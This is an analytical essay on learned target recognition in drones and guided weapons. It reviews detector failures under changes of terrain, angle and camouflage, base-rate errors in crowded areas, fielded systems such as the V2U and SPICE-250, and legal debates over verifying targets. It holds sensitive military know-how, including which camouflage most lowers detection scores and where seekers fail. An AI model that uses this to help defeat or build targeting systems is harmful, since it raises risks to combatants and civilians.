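A network that relies on the background should fail when the background changes, and Shaya found that it did. Shaya used a newer set of radar images, showing 40 models of civilian vehicle, to train a network on two simple landscapes and test it on a factory area, a town and woodland. Accuracy fell from 97 per cent on the training landscapes to 23 per cent on the new ones. Hiding the background raised it to 31 per cent, so the background had caused some of the errors, but most of the loss remained. Another network, which its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images, did not solve the problem either.

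Telling 40 civilian models apart, 13 of them cars, is harder than telling a tank from a car, so these figures probably overstate how often a weapon looking for tanks would fail in new terrain.

Accuracy also fell as the angle of view moved further from those in the training images, from 57 per cent on average at a gap of 15 degrees to 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Shaya then added training images at the test angle for 30 of the 40 models. With a gap of 45 degrees for the other ten, the network recognised them 9 per cent of the time and labelled 90 per cent of their images as one of the 30. Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications, but counted only the labels and not the scores, so a high threshold might have rejected some of them.

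Shaya proposes measuring how far the viewing angle is from that of the nearest training image and passing the decision to a human analyst if the gap is large. A weapon that has lost its link cannot consult an analyst. It could only decline to attack, and its designers would have to build in that option.

Camouflage is a more direct test because armies use it on purpose. Stein and colleagues trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They scored the detector by mean average precision, a measure out of 100 that depends on how many objects it finds, how many false alarms it raises and how closely its boxes fit the objects. The score fell from 86.6 on ordinary photographs to 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Branches and leaves lowered the score the most (to 54.1), followed by netting (60.4). Multispectral camouflage, a covering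 that changes a vehicle's surface more than its outline, lowered it the least (75.4).

The vehicles in these photographs were close and usually in plain view. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The types included the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2, which Ukraine uses, and a weapon that confuses those two could attack its own side. When a vehicle is seen from the air and at a distance, camouflage might also stop the detector from finding it at all.

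Retraining the detector recovered part of the loss. The researchers used an image generator to paint camouflage onto the training photographs, which raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9 without making the detector worse on ordinary ones. Even drawing black bars across the photographs raised it to 62.6. But the generator imitated multispectral camouflage poorly until the researchers gave it real examples, so this method works best against camouflage that its users have already seen.

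An opponent can also design a pattern to fool a detector. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), such patterns cut one detector's score from 99.5 to 38.2 against backgrounds showing different weather and seasons. The researchers edited the patterns and backgrounds into pictures, so a real painted vehicle seen by a moving drone might be easier or harder to recognise.

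Bad weather lowered detection scores less in another test. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports that an old YOLO detector scored between 90 and 94 on an unmodified vehicle at noon, at sunset, at night and in rain, and 79 in fog.

Liezenga and colleagues tested downloaded object detectors without training them on military images. The test footage came from a European defence project that had filmed people, tanks, other military vehicles and cars in snowy Norway and rainy France, sometimes behind trees. The detectors only had to label each object as a person or a vehicle, and the best scored 29.3 out of 100. None reached 10 on a stricter version of the measure for small objects seen from the air.

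Some of those errors would hardly matter to a weapon. Detectors trained on civilian images tended to leave a tank's gun barrel outside the box, which could count as a miss even though they had found the tank. The researchers filmed all the aerial footage in France and all the ground footage in Norway, so the results cannot separate the effect of snow from the effect of viewpoint. They do show that a group without its own military images can't simply download a good tank detector, though manufacturers with large private collections should do better.

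Neither Shaya nor the teams led by Stein and Liezenga tested decoys such as inflatable tanks. A camera detector identifies objects only by their appearance, which a good decoy copies.

### Five tanks among a thousand cars

Even an accurate detector will be wrong most of the time if its targets are rare enough. The following example is illustrative, and the rates do not come from any real weapon. Suppose a detector recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. In an area with 5 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it will produce on average 4.75 correct detections and 10 false ones:

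share of detections that are right = 4.75 / (4.75 + 10) = 32 per cent

If an anti-radiation weapon with the same rates searches an area containing 5 hostile radars and 20 other emitters, it will make an average of 4.75 correct detections and 0.2 false ones, so 96 per cent of its detections will be correct.

The second weapon does better only because there are far fewer things around that it could mistake for a target, not because it is better at recognition. To match it among the thousand cars, the tank detector would need a false-alarm rate fifty times lower, mistaking only one civilian vehicle in 5,000 for a tank.

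Raising the detection threshold would increase the share of detections that are correct. If it cut the detection rate to 80 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, the detector would find four of the five tanks and raise one false alarm, so 80 per cent of its detections would be correct. Camouflage would lower the share. If it cut the detection rate to 60 per cent and the false-alarm rate stayed at its original level, only 23 per cent of detections would be correct.

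Where the weapon searches matters as much as how well it recognises targets. On a stretch of front with 5 tanks and only 10 civilian vehicles, the original detector would be right 98 per cent of the time. The same weapon could therefore attack mostly tanks at the front but mostly civilian vehicles in a town behind it. To predict the result, a crew has to know how much traffic is in the area, and traffic changes while the weapon flies.

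The calculation also assumes that errors are random, but a detector is more likely to repeat the same mistake. If its false alarms come mainly from one model of lorry, a column of those lorries would trigger it repeatedly. Radar recognition has the same weakness. If one of the 20 other emitters is an airport radar that always matches the library, the share of detections that are correct falls from 96 to 80 per cent.

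### Holding a lock and searching for a class

Weapons use recognition software for two jobs. One is to stay locked on an object. The operator marks the object on the screen while the link still works, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it after the link fails. The software has to find the same object in each new image, a fraction of a second later and a few pixels away, but it does not have to classify the object as a tank. A Javelin's seeker works in much the same way.

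In the other job, the operator specifies a type of target and an area, and the software searches the area for any object of that type, as a Harpy does with radars. The thousand cars matter mainly for this job, because every vehicle that comes into view gives the software another chance to make a mistake. When the software is holding a lock on a marked object, only things near that object can confuse it.

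| Weapon | Job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian terminal-guidance modules | Holding a lock | Use at the front, and a drone maker's complaints from May 2025 |
| Lancet-3 (Russia) | Holding a lock | Combat footage from late 2023 and early 2024 |
| Switchblade, Warmate, SkyStriker (United States, Poland, Israel) | Holding a lock, or finding a target the operator designated | Makers' claims up to 2023 |
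| SPICE-250 (Israel) | Finding an assigned target by its type | Maker's claims from June 2019 |
| V2U (Russia) | Searching for a class | Ukrainian reports on captured drones and their use, 2025 |
| Kargu-2 (Turkey) | Disputed | UN panel report of March 2021 and the maker's changing claims |

### Ukrainian modules and the Lancet

Ukrainian engineers developed terminal guidance in response to Russian jamming. The software stores an image of the target and follows the target if it moves, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with this kind of machine vision in March 2024. In May 2025 a manufacturer who had been testing them for almost two years called the technology "raw". It usually worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but worked poorly on small drones at the front and had trouble following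 moving targets. The cameras on those small drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

The geometry of a cheap camera helps explain the last complaint. Suppose the camera has a horizontal field of view of 90 degrees and the detector works on an image 640 pixels wide, the width Liezenga and colleagues used. At 500 metres, the image covers a strip 1,000 metres across, so a tank seven metres long spans four to five pixels. The detectors in their test did worst on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The tank would not be 32 pixels long until the drone was about 70 metres away, which at 25 metres a second is less than three seconds before impact. A narrower field of view would enlarge the tank but show less of the ground, and a higher-resolution image would need a faster computer.

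An operator can sometimes pick out a vehicle that the software cannot, but only if the video is still arriving. The head of another Ukrainian drone company said in the summer of 2024 that Russian jammers stood along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard to stay in contact with drones after launch. If the link fails before the operator has seen a target, the drone has nothing to lock on to. Such jamming gives armies a reason to let drones search for targets themselves, instead of only holding a lock on a target the operator has chosen.

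The technology has since spread, and in 2026 CSIS described automatic target recognition as already routine in Ukraine, but gave no figures for how often it identifies targets correctly. Some Ukrainian developers also claim to have a weapon that searches for its own targets. In May 2025 the minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced a "mothership" drone that carries two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres and, he said, can find, identify and strike targets by itself. The Institute for the Study of War considered it unclear how autonomous the system was, because it was still in battlefield testing.

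Russia began using machine vision on the Lancet-3, a loitering munition, in the second half of 2023. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The software had lost track of the correct target, a failure that a Javelin gunner also risks in a cluttered city. Other footage showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but none showed them pursuing camouflaged targets. By February 2024, Western experts doubted that the Lancet could recognise objects reliably.

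### Western loitering munitions

Western companies had begun advertising similar functions before 2025. Bode and Watts quote AeroVironment's claim that the American Switchblade will follow a target the operator designates, even if it moves. The maker of the Polish Warmate advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode" based on video tracking, but for targets someone has already selected. Elbit, an Israeli company, also calls its SkyStriker fully autonomous but limits it to targets an operator has designated.

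At least eight of the 24 loitering munitions that Bode and Watts catalogued in 2023 appeared to have some kind of target or object recognition software. They found references to AI for only two, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2. They also thought that many of these munitions had a latent ability to select and attack targets alone, even though their makers promised that an operator would approve each strike. If so, a software change could turn a weapon that stays locked on a given target into one that searches for its own, with no visible change to the weapon.

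CSIS's 2026 assessment suggests that Western forces have not yet gone that far. It found that nobody had fielded a drone that could carry out a whole mission by itself, from planning a route to choosing how to strike, and urged the United States to start experimenting with autonomy. According to an undated Royal Australian Air Force note, US Special Operations Command wants something narrower, a small fire-and-forget missile that drones can launch despite jamming. The note mentions computer vision as one of the techniques involved, but it describes a goal rather than a weapon in service.

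### The SPICE-250

Rafael, an Israeli arms company, announced in June 2019 that it had added learned target recognition to the SPICE-250, a winged bomb with a 75-kilogram warhead and a range of up to 100 kilometres. Nearly everything public about this function comes from the company. EDR Magazine's *Rafael unveils new artificial intelligence and deep learning technologies in SPICE 250* gives the company's account of an attack. During the flight, the pilot chooses a target type and assigns each bomb a target. After release, the bomb navigates to the area by measuring its own motion, then uses its camera and recognition software to find the target. It homes in with or without a person involved.

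This sequence resembles a Harpoon attack more than a Javelin attack. The pilot has chosen a target, but the bomb has to find it again on arrival by recognising its type. If the target has moved and a similar vehicle has taken its place, the software may be unable to tell them apart.

Gideon Weiss, a Rafael executive, said in C4ISRNET's *Israel’s Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019) that the company loads three-dimensional models of targets into the bomb, which can then follow a particular convoy and ignore other vehicles. He acknowledged that recognition is more reliable when the data better represent the real target, which fits what Stein and colleagues found with camouflage. He also claimed that flight tests had proven the system's robustness, but the article gives no recognition rates and doesn't describe the test conditions.

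A person can cancel the attack or redirect the bomb through a two-way link until a few seconds before impact. C4ISRNET asked what happens if the bomb cannot find the target that the pilot chose. Weiss replied that users would have to set their own policies for this, including how to define "target recognition probabilities". If customers wanted it, a later upgrade might let a bomb that failed to find its assigned target automatically search for and select another of the same type.

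Rafael has since added a small jet engine to the SPICE-250 for longer range. Egozi calls the bomb "combat-proven" in *AI-Enhanced SPICE 250 ER Extends Rafael's Precision Strike Reach*. Combat use would not by itself show that anyone had used the recognition software, because the bomb can also reach a fixed target by matching the scene below with stored images.

### The V2U

The V2U, a small Russian drone, is the best-documented candidate for a weapon that uses learned recognition to search for a class of target. Ukrainian military intelligence first noticed it at an event in Kazan in September 2024, and its first known use in combat was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes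 the agency as saying that the drone's key feature is its ability "to autonomously search for and select targets". It carries a Chinese minicomputer built around an NVIDIA processor. By mid-May 2025, a Ukrainian observer was reporting 30 to 50 flights a day in three areas of the front, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*.

The Institute for the Study of War describes what appears to be the same drone. It navigates by comparing the ground with stored images, and reportedly detects, classifies and selects targets without waiting for an operator to approve the attack. Up to six fly together, with wings of different colours so that the drones can recognise each other.

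Sources disagree about whether the V2U has an operator link. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, CSIS reports that Ukrainian specialists found no parts for operator control in the drones they examined, and concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. But UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone* reports that operators can take manual control through a Ukrainian SIM card. Both reports could be true if Russia has built more than one version.

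Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in how people see this weapon. Its evidence about the drone's parts is fairly strong, because its specialists had captured drones to take apart. Its evidence about the drone's behaviour is weaker, because a processor that can run a detector does not prove that the drone used one to choose a particular target, and an observer on the ground cannot see whether someone marked the target before launch.

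In its other 2026 paper, CSIS found that nobody had fielded full autonomy and named the V2U as the closest anyone has come. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because a drone can select and engage a target without being able to plan its own mission, which is the ability CSIS thought was missing.

The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in its AI incident database, collects press reports that V2Us hit a market and injured people. CSIS also writes that Russia kept developing the drone despite civilian casualties. If the software chose the market, it may have mistaken a car or a stall for a military vehicle, the most likely kind of error where there are many civilian objects and few or no military targets. But the entry does not establish what the drones had detected, and someone may have deliberately sent them to the market.

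### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a seven-kilogram Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge, a range of ten kilometres and about half an hour of flying time. Many news reports in 2021 described it as the first autonomous weapon to hunt people. They relied on one paragraph of a 548-page UN document, *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021).

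The paragraph describes an offensive near Tripoli that began in March 2020. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, hunted down and attacked supply convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without "requiring data connectivity" with an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

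The panel's wording leaves open whether a Kargu-2 attacked anyone while out of contact with its operator. The "or" means that any particular attack could have been made by another weapon, and a weapon that does not require a connection may still have had one. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the report also does not say for certain that such systems killed anyone. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the passage with an article from The Verge, which took a line about "significant casualties" to mean the retreating troops. In the panel's text, that line follows a mention of Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to refer to them. The passage does not mention learned recognition.

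The manufacturer, STM, has given different accounts of the Kargu-2's autonomy. Before the report appeared, it advertised autonomous and manual modes and "deep learning algorithms", and a 2018 video showed the drone identifying and striking a parked pick-up truck. Afterwards, STM wrote that an operator fully performs the strike and that the drone uses autonomy only for navigation. It also denied that the Kargu-2 can strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM had obvious reasons to advertise autonomy in 2018 and play it down in 2021, so neither account establishes what the drone could do.

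Another possibility is the autonomous fire-and-forget attack presented in the 2018 video, in which the user first entered the target's coordinates. Like a GPS-guided bomb, a drone that flies to coordinates and explodes needs neither an operator link nor target recognition. Such an attack would fit what the panel wrote about connectivity, but not its use of the word "find".

Experts disagreed about the paragraph. Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that it "heavily implies" the drones used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but saw no proof that it had, and pointed out that howitzers and rockets were hitting the same forces. Kallenborn also said witnesses could not resolve the question because a Kargu-2 attacking by itself "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

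## Do the reasons for accepting the older weapons cover learned recognition?

The reasons for accepting the older weapons mostly cover learned recognition when the software holds a lock on a vehicle that a person has marked, but they mostly don't when it searches for any vehicle of a certain type. One drone may be able to do both jobs with the same camera and processor, so whether the reasons apply depends on the job it is assigned as well as its design.

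### The case for treating it as a better seeker

American policy classifies a weapon by what its operator decides, whatever technology its seeker uses. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, applies this to an imaginary air-to-air missile that finds its target with computer vision where communications do not work. As with an AMRAAM, a commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has decided to launch. Nobody can overrule the missile after launch, but for Horowitz it differs from the AMRAAM only in having a smarter seeker. He wants officials to stop using the phrase "human in the loop", because it suggests constant supervision that ordinary guided weapons do not have. The Pentagon's directive requires human judgment about the use of force, which a person can exercise before launch.

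American diplomats reason the same way. A 2017 paper for the GGE, which the Department of Defense has published, describes the law of war as a robust framework for regulating all weapons. In a 2025 submission to the UN, the United States said this law already covers weapons that use AI, as it does any other military capability. If that is right, learned recognition needs thorough testing and a lawful plan of attack, but no separate rules.

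Supporters also have a humanitarian argument. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the GGE, points out that the technology can help armed forces comply with the law. Older seekers set a low standard for telling targets apart. The Exocets that hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, for example, apparently could not tell a supply ship from an aircraft carrier.

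This argument is strongest when recognition is an extra check. If an operator has already marked a vehicle and the software can only refuse to attack it, a bad detector will waste drones but will not add targets. But when the software chooses the vehicle, the same false alarm can kill someone nobody meant to attack.

The case for extension is also strong for marked targets, because even leading critics accept part of it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, but its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) leaves out weapons that are autonomous only in functions such as navigating or locking on to targets that people have already defined. The GGE's June 2026 draft, as quoted by Sari, likewise excludes a system when the people behind the attack determine "the specific target or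 group of targets".

Horowitz's missile is a harder case than he suggests, because he doesn't say whether the pilot has picked out a particular aircraft before the missile turns on its seeker and looks for a target. If the pilot has, and has aimed so that the seeker should find only that aircraft, the missile is an AMRAAM with a better seeker. If it may attack any aircraft that its software recognises as hostile, it selects its own target, as the Harpy does over land.

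He is more cautious about other examples. He would accept an unmanned aircraft that hunts enemy bombers if tests had shown that it could identify them accurately. He expects an autonomous tank to need much more oversight because it could meet so many different things. In general, he finds it easier to imagine such weapons working well on a "cleaner" battlefield. This concedes a good deal to the critics, since a person's decision to launch is the same on a clean battlefield as in a crowded town.

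### The six reasons, one at a time

**A person chose the target.** This is true when an operator marks a vehicle for the drone, and more clearly true than for a Harpoon, whose crew often cannot see the ship. It is no longer true if the software loses the vehicle and locks on to a similar one. Designers can preserve the operator's choice by making the drone abort the attack when it loses its target. Rafael has discussed an upgrade to the SPICE-250 that would instead let the bomb select a second target of the same type.

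Someone who orders a drone to find tanks has chosen only a type, as a Harpy's crew does.

**The weapon acts briefly in a small area.** A drone holding a lock usually flies for less than a minute after the operator marks the target, but a search can last much longer. Bode and Watts found that loitering munitions for use against people could stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours, whereas a Javelin flies 2,000 metres in about 14 seconds. This reason can cover a weapon that searches for a class of target only if commanders limit how long it searches and the weapon keeps to that limit.

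**The target is military by nature.** Tanks meet this test, and the ICRC lists them with military radars, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships. A missile-guidance radar's signal shows that the radar is working, but a camera detects only a tank's appearance, which does not show whether the tank works, has a crew or belongs to the enemy. A burnt-out tank still looks like a tank. Destroying it gains nothing, and the law counts an object as a military objective only if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite advantage at the time. Most attacks on wrecks would only waste a drone, but some might kill passers-by.

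Appearance is a less reliable guide to status for other vehicles. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that targets utility trucks because enemy soldiers use them, and that might attack similar trucks carrying civilians away from the fighting. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries troops for a time and then returns to civilian use before the strike. Better recognition of buses would not solve this, because the bus looks the same in both uses.

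For this reason the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. The GGE's December 2025 draft included this limit, but a later version did not. In August 2026 the ICRC asked states to restore it.

One reason for accepting the older weapons is that holding a lock is fairly simple to test, because the software has one task and a person can see whether it succeeds. Recognising a class of targets is harder to test, because engineers can learn what a trained network responds to only by experiment. American policy relies on those experiments and, according to the Congressional Research Service, requires tests against opponents who adapt. Good test results can make up for the network's rules being unreadable, but only for the places and targets tested. In Shaya's experiments with radar images, accuracy collapsed when the landscape changed.

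The ICRC doubts that testing is enough. It argues that if users cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, launching it is "tantamount to blind firing". It objects most strongly to weapons whose software changes after activation, but the networks in fielded weapons normally stay fixed. A fixed network with a long test record can be predictable without being easy to explain. The ICRC's wording seems to require both, which may be too strict, since a soldier can use a weapon responsibly without knowing why each part of it works.

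**The weapon attacks equipment.** A Harpy cannot home on a person, because people do not emit radar pulses. A camera detector can learn to recognise people as easily as vehicles, so its restriction to equipment depends on a list of permitted classes, which a software update could change.

If the list includes people, the reasons for accepting the older weapons do not apply. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it and fire. Wounded soldiers may lie still, or wave because they are in pain. Some states treat a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law, and it wants to ban their use against people.

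**The older weapons were in service before the debate.** This reason does not cover learned recognition, because Rafael announced its version years after the talks on autonomous weapons began. Anyone who cites the older weapons as precedents therefore has to show that accepting them was right. Bode and Watts complain that diplomats often treat existing practice as "best practices", when it could equally be evidence of what states should prohibit.

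According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use existing autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present. Many of these weapons stay in one place, and in almost all cases an operator supervises them and can intervene. So a navy's experience with a supervised gun that shoots down missiles provides little evidence about using an unsupervised drone over a road.

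Taken together, the reasons for accepting the older weapons apply about as well to a learned seeker that holds a lock on a target as they do to the Javelin. Whether they apply to a learned seeker that searches for tanks depends on the limits its users set and on whether it was tested in conditions like those where it will be used. Roughly the same is true of the Harpy, but tanks are easier to confuse with other things than missile-guidance radars are.

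### When has someone verified a target?

Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. If a weapon finds its own target, it is not obvious who does this, or when. Sari's answer starts by dividing verification into four parts:

- gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings
- assessing how reliable that information is
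- characterising the target legally, which means deciding whether it is something the law allows an armed force to attack
- individuating it, which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one to which those judgments apply

The last part matters because the duty concerns particular objects. Mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets as a type, but that does not establish whether the shape on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Sari supports this reading with the treaty's reference to "the objectives to be attacked" and with war crimes tribunal decisions. In a case about the shelling of Dubrovnik's old town, the judges asked whether any credible intelligence supported treating the specific target as military, and found none. In another case, the judges refused to assess attacks by the general character of the zones where the shells fell.

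The duty also continues until the attack. Sari cites the British military manual, which requires commanders to keep reviewing target lists because a headquarters may stop being a military objective when the unit in it moves.

He then works out who does each part for two weapons, one modelled on the Harpy and the other on the SPICE-250. Pilots normally assign each SPICE-250 bomb a target, but he imagines a broader use in which people send the weapon to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions they do not know.

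| Part of verification | Harpy | SPICE-250 used to search |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People study the enemy's radars beforehand, and the weapon detects signals | People study the types of target beforehand, and the weapon's camera finds possible examples |
| Assessing reliability | People set how close a match must be, and the weapon compares the signal with its library | People set the required certainty, and the software compares the object with what it has learned |
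| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the software can change its own target profiles |
| Individuation | The weapon, when it accepts a signal | The weapon, when it classifies an object, ranks it against others, tracks it and confirms the match |

People always choose the criteria that define a type of target, as the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* also points out. The weapons differ in how much of the remaining selection they do themselves. Sari considers the Harpy's role modest because it recognises a hostile radar by the same signal that defines the category, and attacks as soon as it has confirmed the match. The SPICE-250 has to rely on features that stand in for military status, and must also track the chosen object until impact.

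His third difference is less certain. Rafael says the bomb learns the characteristics of targets before a strike. Sari warns that if the software adjusts its own profiles or thresholds, it begins to share in the legal decision. But people still make that decision if the learning ends before they approve the profile.

He is also a little generous to the Harpy, because for search radars that resemble airport radars, the signal is a stand-in too.

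### Why launch is too early

At launch, the crew of a searching weapon has no particular object to verify. The radar that a Harpy will attack may not have switched on yet. Sari concludes that the crew cannot complete its duty to verify the target at activation, and that the weapon has to carry out the last part later.

Other duties depend on verification. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Nobody can properly make that comparison without knowing where the target is and what is around it. According to Sari, that leaves the people responsible with three options:

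- They can have the weapon send back what it sees, so that a person can judge. This needs a link and takes time.
- They can have the weapon make the judgment, which he thinks current AI systems cannot do well enough.
- They can program it to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would make it much less useful.

In a 2018 article, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini argued against autonomy in weapons on ethical and legal grounds. In a later book that Sari cites, Amoroso accepts that a commander can settle proportionality in advance in one situation, a planned attack with a weapon that does not loiter. This exception would cover the CBU-105 better than the Harpy. Amoroso also argues that people must always take part in verification, partly because they can catch a machine's mistakes.

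Sari disagrees with the "always". If a person could feasibly do the verification and would do it more reliably, the law requires that person's involvement, other things being equal. But if the person takes so long that the target escapes, their involvement may protect no one and lose the military advantage. He argues that a capable machine may then carry out all four parts.

The ICRC reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It accepts that machines can do technical tasks, but holds that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after the weapon is activated, people have to make that decision when they activate it. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that began when someone activated the weapon. It compares this to the law on landmines, where several rules apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

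Under this approach, a commander has to assess in advance every strike the weapon could make anywhere in its area while it is active, taking into account any changes the commander could reasonably foresee. The ICRC admits that this is possible only under strict limits, which it would write into a treaty. The treaty would limit target types, area, duration and number of strikes, and would allow use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

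Sari replies that this position would make every weapon that selects its own targets unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. People would have to finish every legal part of verification before launch, but one part cannot happen until afterwards. Sari adds that the treaty places the duty on people without specifying what tools they may use. A weapon that does not fire when its confidence is too low applies the legal presumption that a doubtful object is civilian, as long as people have set the threshold sensibly.

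The ICRC has a better answer than Sari allows. Suppose a commander knows that the only vehicles in a valley are enemy tanks. The commander cannot know which tank the weapon will hit, but all of them are lawful targets, so hitting one rather than another would not make the attack unlawful. Advance assessment works in that valley but fails where lawful and unlawful targets mix, and the ICRC would say that nobody should launch the weapon in such places. In practice, they therefore disagree about using a weapon with a very good detector where some civilians are present, which Sari might allow and the ICRC would not.

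### Does this unsettle the Harpy?

Sari's argument raises more problems for the Harpy than his fairly relaxed description of the weapon suggests. Verification is the easier part if the Harpy's library contains only signals that no civilian radar produces. Proportionality is harder because the Harpy can detect radio signals but not the people who live next to a radar.

None of his three options works well for the original Harpy. It has no operator link, and without information about its surroundings it cannot weigh the harm or break off an attack when civilians are at risk. The crew would have to know before launch that a strike on any matching radar in the area would be proportionate, and Sari says this kind of advance assessment cannot fully fulfill the duty.

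The ICRC's approach makes the Harpy easier to use lawfully. The ICRC discusses autonomous loitering weapons that attack enemy radars as part of a larger air operation, and accepts that commanders may judge the value of each strike in light of the whole attack. But commanders still have to foresee the harm at each place where a radar might transmit. That is feasible for a desert or a known group of fixed sites, but much less so over several hours if truck-mounted radars can move into a town.

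Newer weapons also make the Harpy harder to justify. The ICRC argues that the duty to minimise civilian harm may sometimes require a commander to choose a weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that does not. An air force that owns both the Harpy and the Mini Harpy, and has a working link to the Mini Harpy, might have to explain why it sent the Harpy, which has no camera. There may have been no such alternative when the Harpy was new.

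So supporters of learned recognition cannot defend it just by saying that it does what the Harpy does. The Harpy itself seems acceptable only if its library of radar signals is carefully chosen and its crew knows about the civilians in the area.

### One drone, two orders

Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres per second and its camera can zoom in on a tank a kilometre away. An operator identifies an enemy tank in the picture and marks it. Twenty seconds later, jamming cuts the link. The drone is now 500 metres from the tank and needs another 20 seconds to reach it.

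Under the ICRC's definition, this is not an autonomous weapon system, because a person picked the target and the software only follows it. The ordinary rules still apply, so the operator should cancel the attack if it becomes clear that something is wrong, but cannot do so after losing the link. A unit that expects jamming should consider before launching that the operator may be unable to cancel.

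Sari's analysis gives the same result. The operator has done all four parts of verification for one particular tank, and the software has to keep the last part valid for 20 seconds. At ten metres per second, the tank could drive 200 metres in that time, perhaps into a street full of people. A Javelin gunner runs a similar risk for 14 seconds. If the tank disappears behind a house for five seconds, it may reappear up to 50 metres away, and another vehicle may be closer to where the software lost it. The drone should then break off unless it can identify the same tank, because a drone that accepts any tank has started to select a target.

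The operator could instead order the same drone to find any tank within ten square kilometres during the next hour and attack it without further approval. This search would be shorter and cover a smaller area than many Harpy missions. But a vehicle moving at ten metres per second can cross an area that size, about 3.2 kilometres wide, in just over five minutes, so information about the traffic at launch will soon be out of date.

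Say the area has 20 civilian vehicles at the start, two more arrive each minute and no tank is there. If the drone sees each vehicle once and its errors are independent, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle depends on the detector and the length of the search:

| Civilian vehicles that the detector mistakes for tanks | One hour (140 vehicles) | Ten minutes (40 vehicles) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 76 per cent | 33 per cent |
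| 1 in 1,000 | 13 per cent | 4 per cent |

These rates are invented, but they show why a detector that is wrong about only one vehicle in a hundred is not safe enough for this order.

The ICRC would consider it unlawful to launch the drone over this traffic if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger a strike. With the weaker detector, any commander who had seen the test results should expect that. Sari would ask whether the drone could verify a target with enough certainty, and whether a person could feasibly have helped. Norway's military manual requires that a target be more likely lawful than not, while the French one requires "reasonable certainty". In the earlier example of five tanks among a thousand cars, only 32 per cent of the detector's detections were right, so it would fail both standards. An hour is also long enough to try other methods, such as a reconnaissance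 drone on a fibre-optic cable, so it would be hard to argue that no person could have checked.

If the same ten square kilometres were a stretch of front that civilians had left, both views could allow the attack. The commander would have to know that the area was still free of civilians, that none of the army's own tanks would enter it and that the detector worked in that terrain. The ICRC would also want the drone to destroy or disable itself if nobody could intervene.

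Civilian presence therefore affects the answer most. Search time and area matter largely because they determine how long, and over how much ground, a commander's information about civilians must stay accurate. A ten-minute search over a busy road can put civilians at greater risk than an hour-long search over an empty field.

The type of target also matters. If the order were to attack trucks instead of tanks, even a perfect truck detector would not distinguish soldiers' trucks from those of fleeing families. The commander would need to know that every truck in the area was a lawful target, which is rarely possible for as long as an hour.

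The ability to abort matters least for the marked tank, because a person has already looked at the target and only 20 seconds remain. It matters much more during the search, but without a link the drone has to stop on its own. A timer that ends the search after an hour would not prevent a mistake in the fifth minute. Programming the drone to break off when people or other vehicles are close to the tank would prevent some of the harm, provided the camera can see them. But it would also let an enemy protect a tank by parking it beside a civilian car.
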